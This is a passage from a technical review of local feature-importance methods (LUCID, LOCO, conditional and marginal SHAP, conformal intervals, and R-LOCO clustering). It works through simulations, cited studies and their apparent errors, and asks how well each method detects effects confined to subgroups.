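| Exact marginal replacement | 0 | 4.55 | 2 | 80 | 0.25 |

CLIQUE does best on the switching function because estimating a conditional distribution only adds error there. When features were correlated, it was about a thousand times less accurate than LUCID. But its errors are close to those of exact marginal replacement in every column of the table, so CLIQUE computed the marginal score accurately and differs from LUCID in what it measures. Wang and colleagues used their own implementation of CLIQUE and judged every method against LUCID's definition. The table therefore shows how well each method approximates conditional replacement, but not whether an analyst should want it.

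LUCID was the most consistent of the methods that target the conditional distribution. Shuffling within subgroups failed in the fourth simulation because the tree that forms the subgroups splits on one feature at a time, and neither $X_2$ nor $X_3$ alone shifts the centre of $X_1$. Repeating the five simulations with 50 random seeds gave much the same ranking.

LUCID was the most accurate method in seven of 16 further settings, which had up to 90 features. CLIQUE or random permutation was the most accurate in each of the four settings with independent features, and the subgroup method was the most accurate in all four where the distribution changed abruptly at a few thresholds. LUCID is also slow, taking about two and a half hours per feature on a credit dataset with 102,209 records, compared with about a minute and a half for random permutation.

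Because its density model is Bayesian, LUCID also gives an interval for each score. Among active observations of the switching function, the 95% intervals contained the correct score 99.4% of the time and had an average width of 0.91. They were thus wider than necessary, but narrower than the gap of 1 between the groups. Coverage fell below the nominal level only where the spread of $X_1$ varied, and there the 95% intervals contained the correct score 92.9% of the time. The intervals include uncertainty about the distribution of the features but not about the fitted model, so a narrow interval is not evidence that a subgroup effect exists in the data.

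### Hour and temperature in the bicycle data

For the bicycle rentals, Wang and colleagues had 8,645 hourly records and five features: hour, working-day status, temperature, humidity and season. They fitted boosted trees and scored each record with a model that had not trained on it. The other features barely predict the hour, so the values that replace it are similar for every record. The hour's importance peaks at commuting times on working days, and these peaks must therefore come from the model, not from the choice of replacement values.

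The subgroup effect explains only part of the peaks, however. At commuting time on a working day, the predicted number of rentals is far above the average over other hours, and most of the score is displacement. Around midday the prediction is closer to that average, and dispersion makes up more of the score. The scores therefore rise and fall within a working day partly because each hour is at a different point on the same curve. A difference between working and other days at the same hour is better evidence of an interaction, but part of that difference is displacement too. Comparing dispersion alone would be cleaner, since it measures how much the predictions vary over the plausible hours of each kind of day.

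Temperature's score also varied substantially over the day, which its global average does not show. The cause is harder to identify for temperature because the other features predict it well. The plausible temperatures shift with the season, so a change in the score can reflect a different range of replacement temperatures, a different model response, or both.

### When the other features predict the feature

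Conditional replacement can give a low score to a feature that the model relies on. In the model $f(x) = x_1$, raising $x_1$ by one unit raises every prediction by one unit, yet at $\rho = 0.99$ the average score is only 0.04. If $X_2$ determined $X_1$, the score would be zero for every observation. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the feature is inactive or that the other features determine its value.

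This can produce a false subgroup. Suppose the remaining features predict $X_1$ to within a standard deviation of 0.1 in one half of the sample and 1 in the other. The average scores are 0.02 and 2, although the model's slope is the same in both halves. ICE curves would show equal slopes, but in the first half most of each curve would cover values of $X_1$ that do not occur there. Comparing the spread of the replacements in the two halves would reveal the cause.

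LOCO has the same drawback. *Disentangled Feature Importance* shows that, under squared loss, LOCO and conditional permutation have the same population target, up to a factor of two: the predictive value a feature adds to all the others. This target is useful for deciding which measurements to stop collecting, but it is unsuitable for finding which inputs carry the signal, because it treats information shared between features as redundant.

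Group scores partly fix this. LUCID can replace several features at once, drawing them jointly given the features outside the group. For the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ in the example above, the group score is $1 + x_1^2$, which again averages 2. But this score is for the pair as a whole, so it does not show that the model uses only $X_1$.

Wang and colleagues compared the group score for temperature, humidity and season with the sum of the three individual scores. Both were small overnight. During the day the group score was much higher than the sum, especially in the evening rush hour. The pair of temperature and season showed a similar excess, while the other two pairs showed little.

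The features' predictability helps explain the pattern. Hour and working-day status account for an average of only 9.5% of the variation in the three weather features, and the other features in the group account for 41% of the rest. For humidity and season, the share explained by the other feature is only 5.4%, so replacing the two together adds little to replacing them separately.

### Conditional and marginal SHAP

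SHAP can use the same conditional distribution, with very different results. The observational value function gives what is usually called conditional SHAP, and the interventional one gives marginal SHAP. For $f(x) = x_1$ with two correlated features, the conditional version expects a prediction of $\rho x_2$ when it knows only $x_2$, and $x_1$ whenever it knows $x_1$. $X_2$ therefore contributes $\rho x_2$ if it comes first and nothing if it comes second:

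$$\phi_2 = \frac{\rho}{2}\,x_2, \qquad \phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}\,x_2.$$

In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) derives the general formula for a linear model with two features. With marginal SHAP, $\phi_2 = 0$ and $\phi_1 = x_1$. The next table gives the scores at $\rho = 0.9$ for an observation with $x_1 = x_2 = 2$. The first two rows are squared changes in the prediction, so only the pattern within each row can be compared across rows.

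| Score | $X_1$, used by the model | $X_2$, unused |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal permutation | 5 | 0 |
| LUCID | 0.23 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.1 | 0.9 |

LUCID gives no credit for the information that correlated features share, while conditional SHAP divides that credit between them. A feature the model doesn't use always has a LUCID score of zero, because replacing it cannot change the prediction. With conditional SHAP, an unused feature can receive almost as much credit as the feature it is correlated with.

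Correlation between features is a second source of leakage, in addition to the averaging over the switching variable described earlier, and it can make a feature the model doesn't use appear to have a subgroup effect. Suppose the model predicts $x_1$ where $x_3 > 0$, which holds for half the data, and zero elsewhere. Suppose also that $X_2$ is correlated with $X_1$ but independent of the switch. The conditional SHAP value of $X_2$ is then $\rho x_2/3$ where $x_3 > 0$ and $\rho x_2/6$ elsewhere, so a plot of these values against $x_2$ would show two lines, one twice as steep as the other.

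Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP is unsound when features are correlated. For two features, its values are the average of two causal attributions, one that assumes $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and one that assumes the reverse. Correlation alone supports neither assumption. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that the choice of value function depends on whether the analyst wants to describe the model or the data. They found that one value function performed better in a credit-risk example and another in a biology example.

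Marginal SHAP is better for finding a subgroup effect in the model, since it never assigns a nonzero attribution to a feature the model doesn't use. But it evaluates the model on the same implausible rows as marginal permutation. Mase and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this. The attacker's algorithm discriminates on real people's data but behaves fairly on artificial rows, so it appears fair under SHAP and LIME.

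They want features that the model does not use to receive credit in an audit of discrimination. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS does not take race as an input, but race can still be associated with the inputs it does take. Their method, cohort Shapley, replaces the expected prediction with the average prediction among real people who resemble the defendant on the known features, so it needs no artificial rows. A non-zero score for race shows that predictions differ between otherwise similar groups of people, even though changing a defendant's recorded race would not change that defendant's prediction.

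## Features with no effect

Conditional SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. More often, a fitted model makes slight use of a feature that has no effect on the outcome, because chance patterns in the training data made the feature look useful. Such a feature is null for the outcome. Its scores scatter around zero, but so can those of a feature that matters for only a few observations.

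### Why the centre of SHAP values says nothing

Recall that, with independent features, every feature's signed SHAP values average zero over the population, whether or not the feature matters.

A regression model might have three independent features, each with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The first has no effect, but the fitted model gives it a slope of 0.03 by chance. The second has a slope of 1 for everyone, and the third has a slope of 1 for 5% of the sample and 0 for the rest. Their SHAP values have standard deviations of 0.03, 1 and 0.12, so any evidence of an effect is in the spread. How large the spread must be to count as evidence depends on how noisy the fit is.

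### One coefficient behind a thousand scores

Ordinary least squares shows where the spread of a null feature's scores comes from. Suppose the null feature has standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, and the outcome has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The scores are

$$\phi(x_i) = b\,(x_i - \bar{x}),$$

where the estimated coefficient $b$ has mean zero and a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 observations and $\sigma = 1$, the standard error is 0.032.

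Because all 1,000 scores share the same $b$, they are only one piece of evidence about the feature. If $b$ is 0.04, everyone with an above-average value gets a positive score, but a second sample might give a $b$ of −0.02 and reverse every sign.

Testing whether a feature's mean absolute score exceeds zero can make a feature with no effect look highly significant. Suppose the feature is standard normal and has a nonzero fitted coefficient $b$. The mean absolute score is about $0.80|b|$, and its standard error, computed as if the scores were independent, is about $0.60|b|/\sqrt{n}$. The coefficient cancels from their ratio, which at $n = 1000$ is about 42 for every such feature, whether or not it has an effect. A plot of the scores against the feature is also misleading, because the points lie on a straight line however small $b$ is.

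The valid test compares the coefficient $b$ with its standard error. Even then, among 100 features with no effect, the largest coefficient is typically 2.7 standard errors from zero. A random forest has no comparable formula for the standard error, but its scores also come from one fit to one training sample, and scoring more observations does not reduce the noise in that fit.

### Moving the reference value

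The centre of the scores also depends on what the method compares each observation with. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a neural network on 2,000 observations of

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_2$ is normal with mean 2 and $X_4$ equals 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. They scored 1,000 new observations with several methods, including integrated gradients. This method adds up the slope of the prediction along a straight line from a reference point to the observation, and so divides the difference between the two predictions among the features.

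The scores of $X_2$ centred near 2 when the reference was zero and on zero when the reference was the feature means, with the same network and observations in both cases. Methods based on Shapley values average over many reference points drawn from the data, and their scores centred on zero for every feature.

The choice of reference value can make a feature's effect look confined to a subgroup when it is not. In the true function, changing $X_4$ moves every prediction by 1. With a reference of zero, $X_4$ scores 0 for 60% of observations and 1 for the other 40%. With the average prediction as the reference, it scores −0.4 for the first group and +0.6 for the second.

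Scores centred away from zero don't prove that a feature has an effect either. In a linear model with a zero reference, a null feature with a mean of 100 and a fitted coefficient that is 0.03 by chance gets scores of about 3, which is more than $X_2$ gets on average.

In another simulation, Koenen and Wright used 20 features, ten of which affected the outcome, and checked how often those ten had the largest absolute scores for an observation. When the effects were linear, plain gradients, which measure the slope of the prediction, separated those ten from the rest almost perfectly, although they had been poor at measuring contributions to a prediction. They probably did well here because a useful feature has a large slope at every observation, whereas its SHAP value passes through zero at the feature's mean. Some Shapley-based methods did better with non-linear effects and large training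 samples. None of these simulations included interactions, so they do not test how well the methods detect a feature that matters for only some observations.

### Where the centre is informative

Error-based scores have a centre that does distinguish null features from useful ones. Return to the least squares example and take the LOCO score with squared error, computed on new observations. If the rest of the model is right, a null feature's score is

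$$\varepsilon^2 - (\varepsilon - bx)^2 = 2bx\varepsilon - b^2x^2.$$

Its average is $-b^2$, or about −0.001 with 1,000 training observations, so leaving out a null feature very slightly improves the predictions. For a feature with a true slope of $\beta$, the average is close to $+\beta^2$.

A single score is still nearly useless, because a null feature's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.06, roughly sixty times their average. But each new observation has its own noise $\varepsilon$, so once the two models are fixed, the scores are independent and averaging them is valid. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues propose fitting both models on one half of the data, then testing on the other half whether the mean score exceeds zero.

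However, the mean dilutes a subgroup effect. If a feature has a slope of 1 in 5% of the sample and the noise has standard deviation 1, the mean score is 0.05. With 500 held-out observations, that is about 1.9 standard errors.

The test concerns the two fitted models. Testing whether the best possible models would also differ is harder. When the true importance is zero, both the estimate and its standard error shrink towards zero faster than usual, so standard intervals and tests have the wrong error rates. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) explain this problem in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*. To fix it, they measure the accuracy of the model with the feature on one part of the data and that of the model without it on another, so that the noise in the two measurements no longer cancels.

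This protection makes real effects harder to detect. In the least squares example with 1,000 observations, the slope must be about 0.4, by a rough calculation, to have an even chance of detection. An ordinary test of the coefficient needs a slope of only about 0.05, but it relies on the linear model being right. Williamson and colleagues also suggest testing whether the importance exceeds a small threshold instead of exactly zero, since a large enough sample makes even a trivial importance statistically significant.

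### Intervals for single observations

Lei and colleagues also construct an interval for the LOCO score of a single observation. They first build a prediction interval $C(x)$ for the outcome by conformal inference, which in its simplest form works as follows. Fit the model on part of the data, find the distance $q$ that covers 90% of the absolute errors on the rest, and take $f(x) \pm q$. The interval for the score is the range of values it would take as the unknown outcome moves through $C(x)$:

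$$W_j(x) = \big\{\,|y - f_{-j}(x_{-j})| - |y - f(x)| \;:\; y \in C(x)\big\}.$$

In their simulation with 1,000 observations, the six features were independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The outcome was $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_3(x_3)$ plus noise, with

$$f_1(t) = \sin(\pi(1+t))\,\mathbf{1}\{t<0\}, \quad f_2(t) = \sin(\pi t), \quad f_3(t) = \sin(\pi(1+t))\,\mathbf{1}\{t>0\}.$$

The fitted model was a sum of smooth curves, one per feature. The intervals above zero were at feature values where the true curves were far from zero. The other three features had no effect, and all their intervals contained zero.

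The definition shows how strong this evidence is. Let $d$ be the change in the prediction when the model loses feature $j$. Then

$$W_j(x) = \begin{cases} [-|d|,\ |d|] & \text{if } |d| \le q,\\ [\,|d|-2q,\ |d|\,] & \text{if } |d| > q.\end{cases}$$

The interval lies above zero only if $|d|$ exceeds $2q$, the full width of the prediction interval. For a null feature, $d$ is close to zero, so the interval almost certainly contains zero. The interval for a feature with a real but modest effect also contains zero. The width of the interval is therefore more informative than whether it contains zero, since a narrow interval around zero means that the two fitted models agree for that observation.

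Lei and colleagues report noise with a standard deviation of 1. This makes $q$ at least 1.64, so the formula gives a threshold of about 3.3. None of the three curves exceeds 1 in size, so no interval could have been above zero with these settings. The noise in the published plot was probably much smaller. A standard deviation of 0.1 would lower the threshold to about 0.33 and produce the pattern they describe.

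An interval can lie above zero for only part of the sample even when the model has no interactions. This model is additive, so the ICE curves for $X_1$ all have the same shape, and the intervals differ because the observations are at different points on that curve. Without $X_1$, the model predicts the average of $f_1$, about 0.32. The change $d$ is therefore +0.32 throughout the flat half of the curve. At $x_1 = -0.1$ it is almost zero, even though the curve has a slope of about −3 there.

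### Coverage on average

For a new observation drawn at random, the intervals for all features simultaneously contain their scores with probability at least 90%. This guarantee requires independent observations from one distribution, but no assumptions about the model or the shape of the noise. The intervals need no correction for the number of features because they all come from the same $C(x)$, and if the outcome falls inside $C(x)$, every score falls inside its interval.

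However, the 90% coverage is an average over observations. Suppose the intervals are right for 94% of the majority and for only 14% of a noisier subgroup that makes up 5% of the population. Overall coverage is still $0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.90$. In a related simulation where the noise grew with $x$, the standard prediction intervals covered too often at low values of $x$ and not often enough at high ones. Scaling the intervals by an estimate of the local noise largely fixed this.

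No method can guarantee coverage at every point with intervals of finite length without further assumptions. With continuous features, usually no other observation has exactly the same values, so there are no other data at that point to calibrate the interval. Lei and colleagues therefore recommend reading the local intervals only "loosely" as statements about single observations.

Selecting observations by their intervals weakens the guarantee further. Among 1,000 intervals with 90% coverage, about 100 are expected to miss the true value, so if only 30 lie above zero, all 30 could be among the misses. Like LUCID's intervals, these also treat the two fitted functions as fixed, so they don't account for the noise seen in $b$ with least squares.

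### What "no effect" can mean

So far, "no effect" has had two meanings, one about the model and one about the outcome. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish more meanings in *Null importance* and ask which of them each method targets.

| Sense | The feature is null if | Methods that target it |
|---|---|---|
| Global functional | the prediction never depends on it | partial dependence, for the average effect only |
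| Local functional | the prediction does not depend on it near one observation | gradients |
| Marginal statistical | it is independent of the outcome | correlation, mutual information |
| Conditional statistical | it adds no information about the outcome to the other features | knockoffs |
| Risk-based | the best achievable error is the same without it | LOCO |
| Causal | intervening on it does not change the outcome's distribution | causal Shapley values |

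When a model has a subgroup effect, a feature is locally null for some observations but not globally null. Small changes to a locally null feature have no effect, but larger changes may. In the simulation by Lei and colleagues, $X_1$ is locally null at $x_1 = 0.5$, but moving it to −0.5 changes the outcome by 1.

A feature can have no effect in one sense but have an effect in another. If an outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, each coin is marginally null, although together they determine the outcome. Each coin's effect reverses depending on how the other lands, so a screen based on marginal association would discard a feature with a strong subgroup effect. Now suppose $X_1$ affects $M$, and only $M$ directly affects the outcome. Once $M$ is known, $X_1$ adds no information, but intervening on $X_1$ still changes the outcome.

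For most methods, a null feature scores zero, but a feature that scores zero may not be null. Raskutti and colleagues attribute this to aggregation, because contributions to different coalitions, or effects in different people, can cancel. LOCO is an exception, because its population value is zero if and only if the feature is null in the risk-based sense. This holds for the best models in the chosen class, not for every model an analyst might fit.

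In one of their ten simulation designs, the outcome was a sum of products of paired features, so each feature's effect had opposite signs in two halves of the sample. With 500 observations, LOCO failed to pick out these features because the fitted models had not learned the interactions. A feature that affects the outcome can therefore have a LOCO score near zero if the model is too weak to learn its effect.

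Partial dependence did well in the same design, although each curve should be flat. This is probably because Raskutti and colleagues applied it to the true function instead of a fitted model. Null features then score exactly zero, so the other features stand out even if they have only slight slopes that arise by chance in a finite sample. In a fitted model, null features would have slight slopes too.

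### From a subpopulation to one observation

The importance of a feature in a subpopulation is easier to estimate than its importance for one observation. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, measure the average gain in accuracy when a feature joins each possible set of other features. Their measure uses the best possible model for each set, so it describes the data and not one fitted model. For a subpopulation $A$, it becomes

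$$\psi_j(A) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} w_S\Big[V\big(f_{S\cup\{j\}},\, P_A\big) - V\big(f_S,\, P_A\big)\Big],$$

where $w_S$ are the Shapley weights, $f_S$ is the best model using the features in $S$, and $V(f, P_A)$ is its accuracy within $A$.

For the switching function with an even split and standard normal features, if $V$ is minus the mean squared error, the formula gives $X_1$ an importance of 0.875 where it is active and −0.125 where it is inactive. The second value is negative because models without access to $x_3$ give $x_1$ a slope of 0.5 on both sides, which makes their predictions worse on the inactive side. The active side still affects the score on the inactive side, but the negative sign shows that $X_1$ does not help there. If the analyst refits the best models within the inactive side, the importance is exactly zero.

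Standard errors grow as the subpopulation shrinks, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of its size. For a subgroup of 5%, they are about 4.5 times as large as for the full sample. In a study of deaths among intensive-care patients, Williamson and Feng found the intervals "quite wide" even with all 4,000 records.

When $A$ shrinks to one observation, the measure becomes a local score. Williamson and Feng say that valid inference at this level "appears difficult, if not impossible", and their large-sample results do not cover it. Each person supplies only one outcome, which is not enough to separate that person's expected value from the noise.

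### Testing a subgroup on fresh data

Someone who finds a subgroup by looking at local scores has usually looked at many possible subgroups. Suppose a feature has no effect, and an analyst compares its least squares slope between the upper and lower halves of each of 20 other, independent features. If each comparison uses a 5% test, the chance that at least one difference appears significant is 64%. A random forest evaluates far more splits than this, and the ones that happen to fit the noise affect its scores.

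Splitting the data protects against this if the analyst fixes the subgroup before looking at the second part. The test then has to use the outcomes in the second part, either through error-based scores or by fitting a new model within the proposed groups. Computing SHAP values for the new observations with the old model doesn't test the subgroup, because the scores will reproduce it even if it is an artifact of the original fit.

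Lei and colleagues illustrate the principle with 200 observations of 500 features, only five of which affected the outcome. Lasso regression on the first half of the data selected those five and twelve null features. On the second half, they estimated the median increase in error from leaving out each selected feature, with intervals corrected for the number of features. The intervals were well above zero for the five real features and around zero for the other twelve.

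An effect is harder to detect in a rare subgroup. Half of 1,000 observations contains only 25 members of a 5% subgroup. If the noise and the feature both have unit variance, a slope estimated from those 25 has a standard error of 0.2, so the test could miss a real effect of 0.3.

### Random features as a yardstick

When no formula gives the noise in a fit, an analyst can add a feature of random numbers, refit the model and compute that feature's attribution scores. If another feature's scores are no more spread out than those of the random feature, there is little evidence that it has an effect.

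However, a single random feature is a poor benchmark. In least squares, its scores all depend on one chance coefficient, so 1,000 scores are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. If that coefficient is tiny, a null feature may look important by comparison. The null feature's coefficient is more than three times the random feature's in absolute value about one time in five. With 19 random features, a null feature has only a 5% chance of having a larger coefficient than all of them.

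The random features should also resemble the feature under test in how they correlate with other features. A null feature whose correlation with another feature is 0.9 has a standard error 2.3 times that of an independent one, so independent random numbers give too low a threshold for it. Knockoffs, which Raskutti and colleagues list among the methods for conditional nullity, are artificial features built to reproduce these correlations.

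Some models make the comparison easy because they supply a coefficient for each observation. Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, use a neural network to produce the coefficients of a regression:

$$g\big(\mu(x)\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j(x)\,x_j,$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted mean and $g$ is a fixed transformation. Each $\beta_j(x)$ can differ between observations. For a random feature it should be zero everywhere, so its scatter indicates how much the coefficients of other null features would vary.

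This form reproduces the switching function exactly if $\beta_1$ is one where $x_3 > 0$ and zero elsewhere, and $\beta_2$ is zero where $x_3 > 0$ and one elsewhere. An inactive feature gets a coefficient of zero, but so does $X_3$ for every observation, even though it is the switching variable. Before discarding a feature whose coefficient is always zero, an analyst therefore has to check whether the other coefficients depend on it. The coefficients are also not unique. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ can be written with $\beta_1 = x_2$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, or with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = x_1$.

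### Models that fit almost equally well

A subgroup effect found in one model may or may not appear in another, even when the models are about equally accurate. In the intensive-care study, Williamson and Feng compared the feature rankings from boosted trees with those from neural networks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP values and 0.39 for LIME, but 0.71 for their own measure, which describes the data instead of the fitted model.

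One response is to study all the good models together. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines a good model as one whose loss exceeds a benchmark model's by at most a chosen fraction. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* defines model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among well-performing models. If the lowest value is clearly above zero, every well-performing model relies on the feature.

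An effect confined to a small subgroup rarely meets this standard. Suppose a feature with unit variance has a slope of 0.5 in 5% of the sample and no effect elsewhere, and the noise has variance 1. A model that ignores the feature has a mean squared error of 1.0125, which is 1.25% above the minimum. It therefore counts as good under a 2% tolerance, so the lowest reliance on the feature among good models is zero.

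Within the subgroup, the same model's error is 25% above the minimum, so a local comparison would exclude it. Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026) propose such a comparison, called ℓ-MCR, in *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*. The method searches for a neighbourhood around an observation where the behaviour of the model or the data is stable, and computes model class reliance there. They prove that it reliably detects such neighbourhoods as the amount of data grows, and report local patterns in synthetic and real data that global scores do not show.

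With limited data, the gain is smaller than the 25% suggests. In a sample of 1,000, a subgroup of 5% has 50 members, and the difference in error between the two models is less than two standard errors. An analyst who draws the neighbourhood from the same 1,000 observations also needs new observations to confirm it.

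## Grouping observations by their scores

Unlike most of the methods described so far, clustering does not require someone to propose the subgroup or the switching variable first. Each observation has a row of local scores, one per feature, and an algorithm can sort similar rows into groups. If a feature matters in only part of the sample, that part may form a separate group, and the analyst can then look for what its members have in common.

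### Clusters of SHAP values

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, called this "supervised clustering". They trained boosted trees on census data to predict the log-odds that a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and computed SHAP values for 2,000 people. They then repeatedly merged people with similar SHAP values into larger groups. Clustering the raw data would have required deciding how many dollars of capital gains count as much as a year of age. SHAP values avoid this because they are all in the units of the model's output.

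The clustering produced several distinct groups of people with similar reasons for their predictions. To judge the clustering, Lundberg and colleagues replaced each person's prediction with the group average and tracked how much of the variance this explained as the groups merged. SHAP values did better than an older score for trees. However, this result is weak evidence of subgroup effects, because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a constant, so people with similar SHAP values have similar predictions in any model.

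Clustering SHAP values can also separate people for whom the features have the same effects. In a linear model with independent features, every feature has the same slope for everyone, but clustering the SHAP values still groups people with similar feature values.

In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Lin and Fukuyama (2025) simulated 1,500 observations with ten features and three classes. The class depended mainly on the signs of the first two features, and one class contained both combinations of opposite signs. The raw data had no visible clusters, but the SHAP values of a boosted-tree model formed four, one for each combination of signs, so observations that belonged to the same class through different sign combinations fell into separate clusters.

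A finer setting then split one of the four clusters in two. The two parts differed mainly in another feature, and the extra cluster contained observations with large negative values of it. That feature's coefficients were the same for every observation, so it did not work differently in the extra cluster.

The clusters also depend on the model. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026), Lin and Fukuyama repeated the exercise with a decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network. All three gave the same four large clusters, but the decision tree added many small ones that corresponded to its leaves. They warn that UMAP, which they used to plot the scores in two dimensions, can show clusters that do not exist.

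### R-LOCO step by step

R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel's method, clusters LOCO scores instead. For regression, the score $\Delta_j$ is the increase in squared error when feature $j$ is left out, divided by the outcome variance $\sigma^2$.

The method has five steps:

1. Divide the data in two. On one part, fit a model with all the features, and then one model without each feature in turn.
2. On the other part, compute $\Delta_j$ for every observation and feature.
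3. Cluster the rows of scores. The default algorithm is affinity propagation, which does not need the number of clusters in advance.
4. Turn the clusters into regions by assigning each new observation to the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values.
5. Average each feature's scores within a region, and give these averages to every observation in it.

To explain a black box, the analyst can use its predictions as the outcome $y$. R-LOCO then needs only a fixed table of inputs and predictions. If the analyst uses the real outcomes instead, the scores describe the data.

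Step 4, as Amoukou and Brunel write it, has a flaw that favors small clusters. Their formula compares the sum of the distances to each cluster's members, and a small cluster has fewer distances to add up. With clusters of 50 and 950 observations, a new observation goes to the small cluster unless its average distance to that cluster's members is more than 19 times its average distance to the large cluster's members. This matters when the subgroup is rare, and comparing average distances would avoid it.

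### Cluster centres in feature space and score space

Amoukou and Brunel's first test model has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

$X_6$ is the switching variable and $X_5$ is never used. In feature space, the two halves of the sample have the centres

$$(0,0,0,0,0,-\tfrac12) \quad\text{and}\quad (0,0,0,0,0,\tfrac12).$$

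They differ only in $X_6$. Now replace each feature with its squared LOCO score, leaving out the constant $\sigma^2$. Where $x_6 \le 0$, removing $X_1$ changes the prediction by $x_1$, so its score is $x_1^2$, with a mean of 1/3. The same holds for $X_2$, while $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$ score zero. Without $X_6$ the best prediction is halfway between the two formulas, so the score of $X_6$ is $\tfrac14(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)^2$, which also has a mean of 1/3. The centres are therefore

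$$\big(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0,0,\tfrac13\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \big(0,0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,\tfrac13\big).$$

The paper's main text has an extra zero in the first of these, but the appendix gives it correctly. In score space, the halves differ in the four features whose effects are present for some observations and absent for others.

Clustering the raw features would not favour $X_6$ over the other features, contrary to Amoukou and Brunel's conclusion that it would merely rediscover $X_6$. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups observations to minimise their squared distances to the group centres. All six features have the same distribution, so cutting the sample in half on any of them reduces these distances equally.

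Clustering in score space works better, but k-means with two clusters still may not find the halves. With exact scores, separating the halves lowers the mean squared distance by 0.11, while separating observations with a high score for $X_6$ from the rest lowers it by about 0.13. If k-means reaches the correct division, it stops there, because every observation is closer to the centre of its own half. This evidently happened in the experiments, where k-means with two clusters recovered 98% of the active features in this model. Leaving the score of $X_6$ out of the rows would make the correct division easier to find.

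To learn what the observations in each cluster have in common, Amoukou and Brunel trained a decision tree to predict an observation's cluster from its features. When the clusters were based on scores, the tree split first on $X_6$ at zero, which identified $X_6$ as the switching variable. The clusters and the regional averages do not identify it on their own. When the clusters were based on raw features, the tree split first on the irrelevant $X_5$.

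Clustering signed SHAP values around centres would not have separated the two halves of the data. Where $x_6 \le 0$, the SHAP values of $X_1$ and $X_3$ are $0.75x_1$ and $0.25x_3$, and in the other half the multipliers are swapped. All of these average zero, so the two halves have the same centre. Taking absolute values first separates the centres, because the average for $X_1$ is then 0.375 where $x_6 \le 0$ and 0.125 in the other half.

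### The share of active features recovered

Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on this model and two others. The second model has ten features and adds squares and square roots to the switch. The third has products of features. One switch selects either $3\sqrt3\,x_1x_2$ or $\sqrt3\,x_4x_5$, and another selects either $3x_6x_7$ or $x_9x_{10}$. Leaving out the switching variables, they checked how many of each observation's $k$ active features were among the $k$ features with the highest scores. The results are averages over 50 runs. The last row follows from the number of features.

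| Method | Linear switch | Non-linear switch | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO with the correct clusters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO with clusters of raw features | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Global LOCO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Ranking at random | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Global LOCO gives every observation the same ranking, so a feature it ranks near the top is active in only half of the observations. LIME's 0.53 on the linear switch matches the prediction of the formula for the default software, because its wide neighbourhood hardly distinguishes active from inactive observations. Clustering the raw features did better than the argument about two centres suggests, probably because affinity propagation made many small clusters, most of which contained observations from only one side of the switch.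 Clustering the scores instead improved the result by 8 to 12 percentage points in the first two models and by 2 in the third.

The SHAP results are much too low. In the linear switch, the absolute SHAP value of an active feature is $0.75|x_1|$ and that of an inactive one is $0.25|x_3|$, so the active feature ranks higher in 5/6 of comparisons. With two active features, two inactive ones and the unused $X_5$, the expected share in the top two is

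$$\frac{43}{54} \approx 0.80.$$

The paper's appendix reports that the exact algorithm from the SHAP library was used, which rules out a poor approximation. According to the main text, the ranking used absolute values and excluded $X_6$. Even if $X_6$ had taken one of the top two places for every observation, the share would have been 0.47. Ranking by signed values would also give 0.47.

The SHAP values themselves appear to have been right, judging by another figure in the paper. After scaling each observation's scores to add up to 1, Amoukou and Brunel found that SHAP gave unimportant features an average of 0.12. Exact values would give between about 0.07 and 0.14, depending on whether $X_5$ and $X_6$ are included. The fault is therefore more likely in the ranking than in the scores, although it is unclear from the published description what the fault was. Leakage can explain a fall from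 1 to 0.80, but not to 0.41.

The criterion also favours group averages. Exact SHAP values miss an active feature mainly when its value is close to the mean, where it contributes little to the prediction. R-LOCO gives such an observation the average score of its group. Averaging absolute SHAP values within the two correct halves would also recover every active feature. Exact LOCO scores would do the same without any clustering, because inactive features score zero. Amoukou and Brunel left ungrouped LOCO scores out of the comparison, so it is unclear how much of R-LOCO's success comes from the clusters.

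### Impure clusters

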